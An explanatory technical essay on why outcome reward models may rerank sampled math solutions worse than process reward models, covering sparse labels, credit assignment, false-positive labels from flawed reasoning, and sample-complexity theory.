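# Sparse outcome rewards and the reranking of sampled solutions: why outcome reward models choose poorly, and when step-level scores choose better

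## Choosing one answer from many samples, and the claim about outcome reward models

Reranking, or best-of-N sampling, improves a language model's answers without changing the model. The model (the generator) writes N separate solutions to the same problem, a second model scores each finished solution, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This works because a model that fails a problem on one attempt may well solve it on another, so a pool of attempts contains a right answer more often than a single attempt does, although identifying the right answer in the pool is hard.

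The scoring model learns to judge solutions from labeled examples. In mathematics, the easiest label to get is whether the final answer is correct, because a program can check it against an answer key. A common view is that scoring models trained only on these labels choose poorly, because one label for a whole solution is too "sparse" a signal, and that models trained with a label for each step choose better.

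### One problem, eight candidates

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) includes a problem about a dairy farmer. She got 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning, 82 yesterday evening, and 18 fewer this morning than yesterday morning. She sold some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left. How much did she earn? The solution takes four steps: 68 − 18 = 50 gallons this morning, 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 in all, 200 − 24 = 176 sold, and 176 × $3.50 = $616 earned.

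Suppose a generator writes eight solutions, or candidates. The candidates and scores below are an invention for illustration.

| Candidate | Reasoning | Final answer | Outcome label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | leaves out this morning's milk | $441 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 2 | correct | $616 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 3 | leaves out this morning's milk | $441 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 4 | forgets the 24 unsold gallons | $700 | 0 | 0.64 |
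| 5 | correct | $616 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 6 | leaves out this morning's milk | $441 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 7 | correct | $616 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 8 | leaves out this morning's milk | $441 | 0 | 0.52 |

The outcome label is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. Researchers use these labels to train scoring models and, later, to grade the chosen answer. The choice itself is based only on the scores.

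For a problem $x$ and candidates $y_1, \dots, y_N$, best-of-N returns

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i} \; r(x, y_i),$$

where $r$ is the score. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, the reward model here works as a reranker and not as a training objective, so the generator stays as it was. In the table candidate 2 wins, and the answer is right. Only the order matters, and in the end only the top of the order. Adding 0.1 to every score would change nothing, while raising candidate 4 from 0.64 to 0.75 would lose the problem.

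Majority voting chooses an answer without a scoring model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sample many solutions and return the most frequent final answer, $\arg\max_a \sum_i \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$. This works if correct reasoning converges on one answer while mistakes lead to many different ones, an explanation that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also gives. In our example, four candidates make the same omission, so the vote returns the wrong answer, $441. Voting usually helps, though. With 40 samples from Google's PaLM-540B, it raised accuracy on grade-school word problems from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Since a scoring model costs money to train and run, it should at least choose better than a majority vote.

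Neither method can return a correct solution that the generator never wrote. Pass@N measures this ceiling: it is the share of problems with at least one correct candidate among N. If the generator solves a given problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in N tries is $1 - (1-p)^N$, and Pass@N is the average of that over problems. In practice researchers draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones and, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sets out, estimate

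$$\text{Pass@}N = 1 - \binom{n-c}{N} \Big/ \binom{n}{N}.$$

With three correct candidates among eight, a random four of them include a correct one with probability 1 − 5/70, or about 93 percent.

Selectors vary widely in how close they come to the ceiling. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, ran the small model GPT-5.4 nano on the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One attempt solved 67.0 percent of the tasks, eight attempts included a correct repair for 79.0 percent, and their selector reached 76.4 percent, which is 78 percent of the available gain. Selection did much worse in formal geometry. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 samples raised Pass@N from 60.32 to 68.93 percent, but the accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 37.87 to 37.99 percent. *Large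 Language Monkeys* (2024) also found that majority voting and reward models levelled off before 100 samples, well below a ceiling that was by then nearly perfect.

More sampling cannot close this gap by itself, as Sunkaraneni and colleagues show with a small proof. In their example, a task has M possible actions, all but one of them good, and the generator picks uniformly among all M regardless of which one is bad. For large M, nearly every sample is good. But the distribution of samples is the same whichever action is bad, so drawing more of them does not help a selector avoid it. The selector needs information from another source, which in reranking is what the scoring model learned in training.

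### Outcome labels and step labels

Candidate 1 has three steps: 68 + 82 = 150 gallons; 150 − 24 = 126 gallons sold; 126 × $3.50 = $441. Its outcome label is a single 0, but step labels give more detail. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to find the first major mistake, then marked every step before it correct and every step from there on incorrect. Under that rule candidate 1 gets 1, 0, 0. The multiplication in the last step is correct, but the step gets a 0 because its label describes the whole solution up to that point.

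An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to score solutions from outcome labels only. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step and usually learns from step labels. Uesato and colleagues were among the first to use these names. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, makes the same distinction between models that judge the output as a whole and models that judge its intermediate steps. A PRM gives each candidate several scores, but reranking needs one, so users must also choose a rule for combining them, such as taking the product of the step scores or the lowest of them.

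Step labels take far more human work to collect than outcome labels. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions for each of about 7,500 training problems and graded them automatically, which gave about 750,000 outcome labels. Uesato and colleagues needed people to read the reasoning, and collected 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

Most of the evidence comes from a few sets of problems. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released, holds 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They estimate that fewer than 2 percent contain a serious error, but one of the three examples they print has one. In that problem, six people at a party drink 22 of 36 sodas, which leaves 14. The printed solution mistakenly adds 3 to the number drunk and gets 11, so an outcome label would mark a correct solution wrong.

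MATH is harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, with 7,500 high-school competition problems for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, and each has a final answer that a program can check. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) kept a random 500 of the test problems for evaluation, now called MATH-500, and moved the other 4,500 into their training data. Researchers still use MATH-500 to test reranking. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports results on it for 8 to 128 candidates.

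### The claim and where it comes from

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) says in its opening paragraph that, because of "the sparsity of outcome rewards", outcome reward models (ORMs) "often yield suboptimal performance when reranking responses at inference". The same sentence adds that ORMs are unstable and inefficient in reinforcement learning (RL), where a model learns by trial and reward. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 keeps the sentence. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) repeats the idea, calling dense process rewards the more effective choice at inference.

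The claim is that ORMs rerank poorly and that sparse rewards are the reason. Whether they rerank poorly depends on the comparison. Nearly every selection method, including a PRM, falls short of Pass@N, so that comparison can't show a weakness specific to ORMs. Majority vote is a fairer test, and the most informative one is a PRM choosing from the same candidates. Even if the PRM clearly won, that wouldn't show that sparsity was the cause, because ORMs and PRMs often differ in more than how densely their training data is labeled. They may also have been trained on different solutions, in different amounts, with different rates of label error.

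To support the reranking half of the sentence, Yuan and colleagues cite Lightman and colleagues, who found that a PRM was better than an ORM at choosing solutions on MATH. Lightman and colleagues explain the result by credit assignment, which means working out which steps caused a solution to succeed or fail. Step labels show where the mistake in a failed solution is, whereas an ORM has to locate it without them. The experiments show that the form of supervision made a difference, but the explanation is an interpretation, which Lightman and colleagues say they "believe" accounts for the PRM's strength. Yuan and colleagues still see a use for outcome labels, since the method they propose derives step scores from those labels alone.

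### Late feedback and thin lessons

"Sparse" comes from reinforcement learning, where it usually describes feedback to the generator. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token counts as an action. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) write the usual reward as the reward model's score when the text is complete and zero at every token before that. A solution of 300 tokens therefore receives 299 zeros and one score. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) explain that the generator can hardly learn from this which tokens led to the reward. Yuan and colleagues cite both papers for the reinforcement learning half of their sentence. Chan and colleagues spread the reward over the text using the reward model's internal attention weights, while Cao and colleagues use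 a second language model that marks good and bad passages.

Outcome rewards are both delayed and sparse, which *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists as separate difficulties. Rewards are delayed when they come long after the actions that led to them, and sparse when little of the experience carries any reward.

Delayed feedback does no harm in reranking, because all eight candidates in the table are complete before the scoring model runs and the system has nothing to decide until then. Yuan and colleagues explain that an ORM gives no feedback until the last token. That is a real handicap when training a generator, but a reranker can wait for the last token. A reranker also needs only one number per candidate. An ORM outputs a single number, and the system combines a PRM's step scores into one before comparing candidates. Chan and colleagues list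 best-of-N among the methods that avoid the optimisation problems of RL.

If sparsity hurts reranking, it must do so earlier, while the scoring model is being trained. The model may learn too little from one label per solution about what separates right reasoning from wrong, which would make its scores less accurate on new candidates. This claim is narrower than the one about RL, and the problem is easier to fix, because outcome labels can be numerous even though each solution gets only one. The GSM8K experiments used 750,000. The effect on reranking depends on how much a scoring model can learn from each label, and whether a large supply makes up for how little information each one carries.

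Search over partial solutions differs from reranking because the system must choose before the solutions are finished. In beam search, for instance, the generator proposes several next steps, a scorer ranks the unfinished solutions, and the search extends only the best of them. A score that is meaningful only for a finished solution comes too late to guide this choice. Sunkaraneni and colleagues note more generally that a check on completed outputs need not help in choosing among intermediate ones. A PRM therefore has a natural advantage in search, but that advantage is not evidence that it is a better reranker. Choosing earlier can also increase error. In early experiments, Uesato and colleagues let a reward model choose after each step instead of among full solutions, and final-answer error rose by 1 to 2 percent.

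When a reward model ranks finished candidates, sparse labels can affect the choice only through their effect on training and then on the scores. The effect can disappear at any of these steps. Sparse labels may still produce a good scoring model if there are enough examples or the training method is suitable. A model with mediocre scores may still rank a correct candidate first, and a model that is accurate on most candidates may choose a wrong one because it overrates that candidate.

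## How an outcome reward model is trained and what its score means

Most later ORMs follow a recipe from Cobbe and colleagues, who called their scoring model a "verifier". They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the GSM8K training problems for two epochs, or passes through the data, to make a generator. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from the generator and trained a second model for one epoch to predict the solutions' outcome labels. At test time, this second model reranks 100 solutions to each new problem.

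Cobbe and colleagues kept the generator's training short because, with more epochs, its 100 samples grew more alike and fewer problems had a correct solution among them, even though its single best guess kept improving. The verifier starts as a copy of the generator, and its score comes from its output for one reserved token in the vocabulary. They also kept training the verifier to predict ordinary text, which helped. Lightman and colleagues later dropped the text prediction, and Uesato and colleagues trained their model to predict the word "correct" or "incorrect" after every step. Generative verifiers, which write out a check before giving a verdict, can learn from the same labels.

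On the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. With few training problems the verifier did not help, probably because it memorised their answers before it learned anything general about correct reasoning. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the verifier may often rely on coarse heuristics instead of checking solutions thoroughly.

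The 6-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy rose with the number of solutions it ranked per problem, up to about 400, and then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Taking a vote among the answers of several top-ranked solutions improved results further. This worked best with the top three to five of 100 samples, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

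### One label, copied to every token

Suppose a solution has $T$ tokens and an outcome label $r$, which is 1 or 0. After each token $t$ the model outputs a probability $p_t$ that the solution is correct. The usual loss, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives it, is the binary cross-entropy averaged over tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\, r\log p_t + (1-r)\log(1-p_t)\,\Big].$$

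If the model outputs 0.9 and the label is 1, that token adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, to the sum. If the label is 0, it adds −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most. Cobbe and colleagues used the squared error $(p_t - r)^2$ instead and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

The label $r$ has no subscript $t$, because every token in a solution has the same target. In candidate 1 of the dairy problem, the first step (68 + 82 = 150 gallons) is correct, but training pushes its score toward 0 because the solution later leaves out this morning's milk.

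A model can also learn to predict only once, after the last token. Cobbe and colleagues compared this solution-level verifier with a token-level one, which predicts after every token. The token-level verifier learned more slowly, since judging an unfinished solution is harder, but it ended up more accurate and was still improving when the other had begun to overfit. They suspected that predicting throughout the solution pushes the model to judge the reasoning instead of memorising answers. However, the solution-level verifier reached a similar accuracy once they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to limit overfitting. Since the token-level verifier's extra targets all copy a single label, they add no information about where a solution went wrong, and much of their benefit may have come from limiting overfitting.

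### What the score means partway through

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, worked out what a model learns from these copied labels. Suppose $k$ training solutions to a problem share the same opening, and $m$ of them end in the right answer. The model sees identical text in all $k$ cases, so it has to give them all the same score $v$. The total squared error at that point is

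$$m(1-v)^2 + (k-m)v^2,$$

which is smallest at $v = m/k$. Cross-entropy has its minimum at the same value. The best score for an unfinished solution is therefore the share of solutions with that opening that turn out right, which estimates

$$P(\text{final answer correct} \mid \text{problem, solution so far}).$$

In reinforcement learning this is called a value: the expected reward from a given point onward.

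Suppose 100 sampled solutions to the dairy problem open with 68 + 82 = 150, and only 30 of them then add this morning's milk and reach $616. The ideal score after that opening is 0.30 because this generator usually makes a mistake next, even though a step label would mark the step correct. The same opening would have a higher ideal score with a more accurate generator. Once a solution adds the missing 50 gallons, its score should rise.

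After the final answer, the generator has nothing left to write that could change the outcome. The answer is either right or wrong, so the ideal score is 1 or 0. A score in between, such as candidate 2's 0.72, reflects the reward model's uncertainty.

Real models only approximate these ideals because most long openings occur just once in the training data, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. Cobbe and colleagues show the token-by-token scores for five hand-picked solutions. In one, the score declines and then drops sharply after the solution gives the total spent as $64 instead of $88. In another, the verifier misses a mistake in the second step and accepts the wrong answer.

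An ORM trained this way produces a score at every token, although its labels record only the final outcome. Reranking usually uses just one of these scores. Lightman and colleagues, for example, use the score at the final token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists alternatives, including the mean, the minimum and the product of the token scores. Yu and colleagues use the intermediate scores to guide search, which requires estimates of the chance of eventual success. The common description of ORMs as giving no score until the last token fits how people use them, and models trained to predict only once, but not the token-level design.

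The scores also depend on the reasoning, not just the final answer. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions matched step labels more closely than outcome labels. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this by keeping the last step of each solution and replacing the earlier steps with steps from other solutions. The ORMs became much less accurate, and the 7-billion-parameter models lost more accuracy than the 1.5-billion-parameter ones. A model that had only memorised which answers go with which questions would have done about as well as before, so the result rules out pure memorisation, although mismatched steps are easier to detect than a subtle error.

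### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A solution with faulty reasoning still gets an outcome label of 1 if its final answer is right. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly finds that he uses 6 a day, but then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplies 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12.

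Whether this label is an error depends on what it is meant to record. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, notes that choosing final-answer correctness as the standard is itself a decision. The mask solution is correct by that standard but a false positive if the label is meant to record valid reasoning. Picking it would usually count as a success in reranking experiments, because they usually grade the chosen solution by its final answer too. The harm comes through training, when an ORM learns to reward a method that will fail on other problems.

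Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted such flaws into six types. One is numerical coincidence, as when a solution cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4, which is correct. Cancelling the 6s in 36/64 gives 3/4, but the correct answer is 9/16. The most common type, 34 of the 131 flaws they counted, was applying an operation without checking that it is allowed, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero. In a "miracle step", the correct result appears with no valid derivation before it.

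Estimates of how common false positives are depend on the problems and on how strict the graders are. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports that, in a manual check of answers to 100 MATH problems, about 8 percent of the correct answers came from faulty or incomplete reasoning. The rate was 30 percent at the hardest level, though that figure rests on at most 20 solutions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, also found higher rates on harder problems, and drawing more samples did not eliminate false positives. Their graders could overlook minor slips that did not affect the answer, while Mang and colleagues count such slips as flaws.

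Stronger models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues tested several on 32 problems that a smaller model had solved only through faulty reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them through flawed reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them through flawed reasoning. The problems were chosen for this difficulty, so the rates should be lower on ordinary problems.

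Lee and colleagues find that 15.3 percent of the solutions in ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with human step labels, have a wrong step but a right final answer. They describe these as cases where the model recovers from an earlier mistake. A positive outcome label is fair if the solution really does correct itself, but a solution that reaches the right answer by luck gets the same label.

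### Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions make lucky answers much more likely. Suppose that a generator reasons soundly on some share $s$ of its attempts and always gets those right. On the rest its derivation is wrong and lands on one of the options at random. With four options, one wrong derivation in four reaches the right answer, and with ten options, one in ten. If $g$ is that chance, the share of positive labels that belong to faulty solutions is

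$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}.$$

For 1,000 sampled solutions this gives:

| Sound solutions | Options | Faulty solutions with the right answer | Share of positive labels that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 150 | 27% |
| 400 | 10 | 60 | 13% |
| 100 | 4 | 225 | 69% |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 47% |

On the harder question with four options, most of the solutions that the ORM learns to score highly contain faulty reasoning. With ten options, the share falls but is still nearly half. Difficulty matters more than the number of options here, because hard questions produce few sound solutions and many chances to guess.

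A model's chance of guessing the right option can differ from one in four. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that models can raise it by ruling out obviously wrong options. A tempting wrong option could lower it. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical model trained with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions alone, and reports cases where the model reached the correct letter through illogical or factually wrong reasoning. The developers of Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 either dropped multiple-choice questions from training or rewrote them as open-ended ones.

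Open-ended answers do not fully solve the problem, because a model may already know the answer. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing almost never works. But when Mang and colleagues prevented a model from reasoning before it answered, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely responses for 33 to 73 percent of problems, depending on the benchmark. They think memorisation from earlier training probably contributed.

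### How much wrong labels hurt the ranking

Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. *TinyV* (2025) documents correct answers that rule-based checkers reject, mostly because the answer or the key contains ordinary words as well as mathematics. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that a faulty solution gets a positive label and $\rho^-$ the chance that a sound one gets a negative label. If the evidence in a solution makes it sound with probability $q$, and the label errors are otherwise random, the best score for it is

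$$\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,q.$$

This rises with $q$ as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1, so random errors leave the ideal ranking unchanged. With four-option guessing and no rejected correct answers, a clearly faulty solution should score 0.25 and a clearly sound one 1. But the errors shrink the gap between the scores of good and bad solutions, so the model needs more examples to learn the difference.

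Systematic errors in the labels can change how an ORM ranks solutions. *Checking the Checkers* uses the term for errors that depend on some property of the response, such as its format. If a checker keeps rejecting answers written in words, the ORM will learn to give those answers lower scores. If a shortcut works on most of the training problems, the ORM will learn to favour solutions that use it, and more labels of the same kind will only make it more confident.

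Lightman and colleagues trained small ORMs on the same solutions with two sets of outcome labels, one from checking final answers and one from a large PRM's judgement of the whole solution. Training on the PRM's labels produced a noticeably better reranker. Both sets had one label per solution, so they were equally sparse. At least some of the weakness of ORMs on MATH therefore comes from wrong labels, a problem that Lightman and colleagues say the dataset arguably exaggerates.

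### Correctness and human preference

Chatbot developers use another kind of reward model, trained on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. The standard version, named after the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, has the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected one and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model usually gives one score, at the last token. Because it also judges the response as a whole, it is easy to mistake for an ORM, but it learns what people like, and a clear, well-written solution with a wrong answer may please them.

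Some researchers train on pairs in which the preferred response is a correct solution and the rejected response is an incorrect one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes much of the confusion over the name "ORM" to these models and says they are technically not ORMs, because they use the preference loss. For sparsity, though, the source of the labels matters more than the loss. A model trained on correctness pairs still learns only from final answers, so its results bear on the claim about outcome labels. A model trained on preferences that don't track correctness may lose to a PRM simply because it learned to judge something else.

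The loss affects what the scores can be used for. The preference loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so their overall level is arbitrary. This doesn't matter in best-of-N, but it does in weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all candidates that share an answer. Adding a large constant to every score turns weighted voting into a plain majority vote. An ORM's probabilities have a fixed scale, so they avoid this problem.

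## What one label per solution leaves the model to work out

Even when every outcome label is right, an ORM still faces a credit-assignment problem. Lightman and colleagues use this problem to explain why the PRM does better than the ORM on MATH.

Candidate 4 in the dairy problem correctly finds that the farmer got 50 gallons this morning and 200 gallons in all, then multiplies 200 by $3.50 without subtracting the 24 unsold gallons. Its step labels are 1, 1, 0. Its outcome label is 0, and would still be 0 if the mistake were in the first step. For candidate 2, which is correct, the step labels are 1, 1, 1, 1 and the outcome label is 1, so the step labels add no information.

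The two kinds of label therefore differ only on failed solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately had annotators stop at the first mistake, because labels on later steps would have given the PRM a further advantage and made the comparison harder to interpret. Stopping there also keeps the human effort similar for the two methods, because without an answer key, a person checking whether a solution is correct has to look for its first mistake anyway.

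All this assumes that a solution with a correct answer also has correct reasoning. In a false positive such as the face-mask solution, step labels also correct a misleading outcome label, but a stricter outcome label would do the same.

Lightman and colleagues argue that credit assignment is hardest on hard problems. When most solutions contain a mistake somewhere, another negative label adds little the model could not have guessed. Step labels remain useful because wrong solutions often begin with correct steps. In the main phase of collecting PRM800K, their set of 800,000 step labels, they mostly showed annotators convincing wrong solutions. Only 13 percent of the solutions were correct, but 74 percent of the labeled steps were. With outcome labels, every token in the other 87 percent of solutions would have had a target of 0.

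An ORM can still locate mistakes by comparing solutions. Of the eight dairy candidates, the four that leave out this morning's milk all fail, while three of the four that include it succeed. From enough examples like these, a model can learn that the omission leads to failure, even though nobody labeled that step as wrong.

Such comparisons are possible only if some samples are correct. If a generator solves a problem 10 percent of the time, 100 samples will almost certainly include a correct one. If it solves the problem 1 percent of the time, the chance that no sample is correct is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent, in which case all 100 labels are identical. The reward model can then learn about that problem's mistakes only if they also occur in problems that the generator sometimes solves.

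### Counting the bits

Information theory gives a rough measure of how much each label adds. Observing an event of probability $p$ provides $-\log_2 p$ bits of information, so likely events provide little. If 90 percent of solutions are wrong, a negative label provides $-\log_2 0.9$, or about 0.15 bits, and a positive one provides 3.32 bits. The average is 0.47 bits per solution.

Now suppose that each solution has ten steps and that the first mistake in a failed solution is equally likely to be in any of them. Naming the step adds $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. The step labels on a failed solution then carry 3.47 bits in total, about 23 times as much as its outcome label. Averaged over all solutions, including the correct ones, the advantage is smaller:

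| Share of solutions that are wrong | Bits per solution, outcome label | Bits per solution, step labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.66 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 3.46 | 7.4 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 3.37 | 42 |

This fits the argument about hard problems, but the calculation generously assumes that the labels contain no errors and that the first mistake is equally likely to occur at any step. These assumptions give the largest possible figure. If each step instead has a 21 percent chance of going wrong, about 90 percent of solutions still fail, but the first mistake tends to come early, and its location adds about 3.0 bits.

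The calculation also assumes that the scoring model's only information is the overall failure rate, but the model has the solution itself as well. If a step contains 68 + 82 = 140, a model that can add can find the mistake without a step label, so the label adds almost no information. The better a model is at checking solutions before training starts, the less information either kind of label adds.

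A label with more bits also doesn't necessarily produce a better ranking. If each label gave the number of words in the solution, it would carry several bits, but the model would learn nothing about correctness from it. The location of a mistake is much more relevant, but a reranker never has to report it. An ORM that gives a low score to every solution that leaves out this morning's milk ranks those solutions well, even if it couldn't identify the faulty step.

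Having more labels can also make up for how little information each one carries. Cobbe and colleagues labeled about 480 times as many solutions by outcome as Uesato and colleagues labeled by step, a far higher ratio than any in the table. That ratio overstates the advantage of the outcome labels, because 100 solutions to the same problem repeat many of the same mistakes and so provide less new information than 100 unrelated ones.

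### How many labeled solutions a scoring model needs

Learning theory measures this more directly, by the number of labeled examples needed to guarantee an accurate model. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies a verifier that reads a solution step by step and outputs yes or no after each step. Each solution in its training data is labeled either as correct or with the location of its first mistake.

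Suppose that the learner chooses from a finite set $H$ of possible verifiers, one of which is perfect. Then

$$m = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

labeled solutions are enough to find, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a verifier with an error rate of at most $\epsilon$. An error here means rejecting a correct solution or failing to identify the first mistake in a faulty one.

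In the proof, the learner discards every verifier that disagrees with a label and picks any one of the rest. A verifier with an error rate above $\epsilon$ agrees with all $m$ labels with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\epsilon m}$. The formula makes $m$ large enough that probably no such verifier remains. With a million possible verifiers, a 5 percent error rate and a 1 percent chance of failure, $m$ is 369.

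The same calculation works for outcome labels if the aim is only to judge whole solutions. A verifier now counts as wrong when its overall verdict is wrong, and a disagreement between that verdict and an outcome label rules it out. Again, 369 solutions are enough if the labels reflect valid reasoning. The remaining verifier may put the mistake in the wrong place, but that does not affect which solution a reranker chooses.

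In this theory, the number of solutions needed with first-mistake labels grows only with the logarithm of the maximum solution length when the set of verifiers is infinite but has limited complexity. By a similar argument, growth is also logarithmic with outcome labels when the verifier only has to judge whole solutions.

These numbers are only guarantees, so the two kinds of label may still differ in practice. Step labels can eliminate bad verifiers sooner. If 90 percent of solutions are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything has about a 12 percent chance of agreeing with 20 outcome labels in a row. If it must also name the faulty step, which is equally likely to be any of ten, and it always names the first, it is right on only 9 percent of solutions and has less than a 0.1 percent chance of being right on three in a row.

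That example also shows why hard problems need more data. A verifier that rejects every solution has an error rate of only 10 percent but is useless for ranking, so the target error rate $\epsilon$ must be well below the share of correct solutions. Lowering $\epsilon$ from 5 percent to 0.1 percent raises the number of outcome labels needed for the guarantee from 369 to about 18,400.

The theory also leaves out computation. Training cannot check every possible verifier, and instead adjusts a neural network's weights a little at a time. Labels that locate mistakes may make this search much easier, even when outcome labels contain enough information in principle. Multiple-instance learning, where one label covers a group of items, has the same difficulty.

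### What accurate outcome predictions imply about the steps

A model that predicts outcomes well must know something about the steps, as *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows for generative verifiers. Let $R$ be the solution, $Z$ the check that the verifier writes, $D$ the true outcome and $Y$ the step labels. Combining the paper's two bounds gives

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R).$$

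The left side is the information the written check contains about the step labels. The right side contains the uncertainty about the outcome before the check, the uncertainty due to the verifier's error rate $P_e$, and any uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known.

Suppose again that 90 percent of solutions are wrong, so the initial uncertainty is 0.47 bits, and that the step labels fully determine the outcome. A verifier with a 2 percent error rate must have at least 0.33 bits of information about the step labels. A verifier that always predicts failure has a 10 percent error rate, so its bound is zero.

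A verifier can have the guaranteed 0.33 bits without locating any wrong step, because knowing only that some step is wrong already counts as information about the step labels. The full step labels carry 3.46 bits in this example. The guarantee is even weaker when outcomes depend only loosely on the steps, as with lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

### A claimed gap of $n/\ln n$

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), states that for solutions of $n$ steps, a verifier needs about $n/\ln n$ times as many training examples with outcome labels as with step labels. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

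The ratio depends on a condition that Guo calls chain non-redundancy: two generators must be able to produce the same distribution of final answers through different intermediate steps. In the argument, $n$ generators each make extra errors at a different step and fewer errors elsewhere, so that all have the same overall success rate. The learner cannot distinguish them by outcome rates alone and has to search $n$ possible locations for the extra errors. Guo states that learning from either kind of label takes similar amounts of data if non-redundancy fails.

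The printed proof does not establish the ratio. Up to a common constant, the theorem gives an error of at most $n\ln(T/n)/T$ after $T$ examples with step labels, and at least $n\ln T/T$ with outcome labels. Dividing the second bound by the first gives $\ln T/\ln(T/n)$, which approaches 1 as the data grow. The longer proof in the appendix gives only a lower bound of order $1/\log T$ on the error ratio, which is too weak to show that outcome labels are worse. The $n/\ln n$ formula is therefore best treated as a conjecture.

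Guo also reports that on MATH, where the solutions averaged 14.3 steps, outcome labels required 4.8 times as many examples as step labels to reach a verifier error of 15 percent. The formula predicts 5.4, or about 4.1 after an adjustment for errors in the step labels. A gap of this size is plausible, but a measurement at one average length cannot show how the gap grows with the number of steps.

### Learning a policy from outcomes

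Most of the other theory concerns reinforcement learning, where the goal is to find a good policy, a rule for choosing each next step. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) study the offline case, in which the learner has only a fixed set of past attempts. They prove that learning from outcomes requires at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards, meaning that the extra factor is bounded by some fixed power of the number of steps, $H$.

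Their method fits a reward for each step so that the rewards in an attempt add up to its observed total. It then gives these estimated rewards to any algorithm designed for step-level feedback. For a policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated value is at most of order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions that the learner considers, and $C$ measures how well the data cover the policy. For a fixed error, the number of attempts grows with $H^3$ and with $C$.

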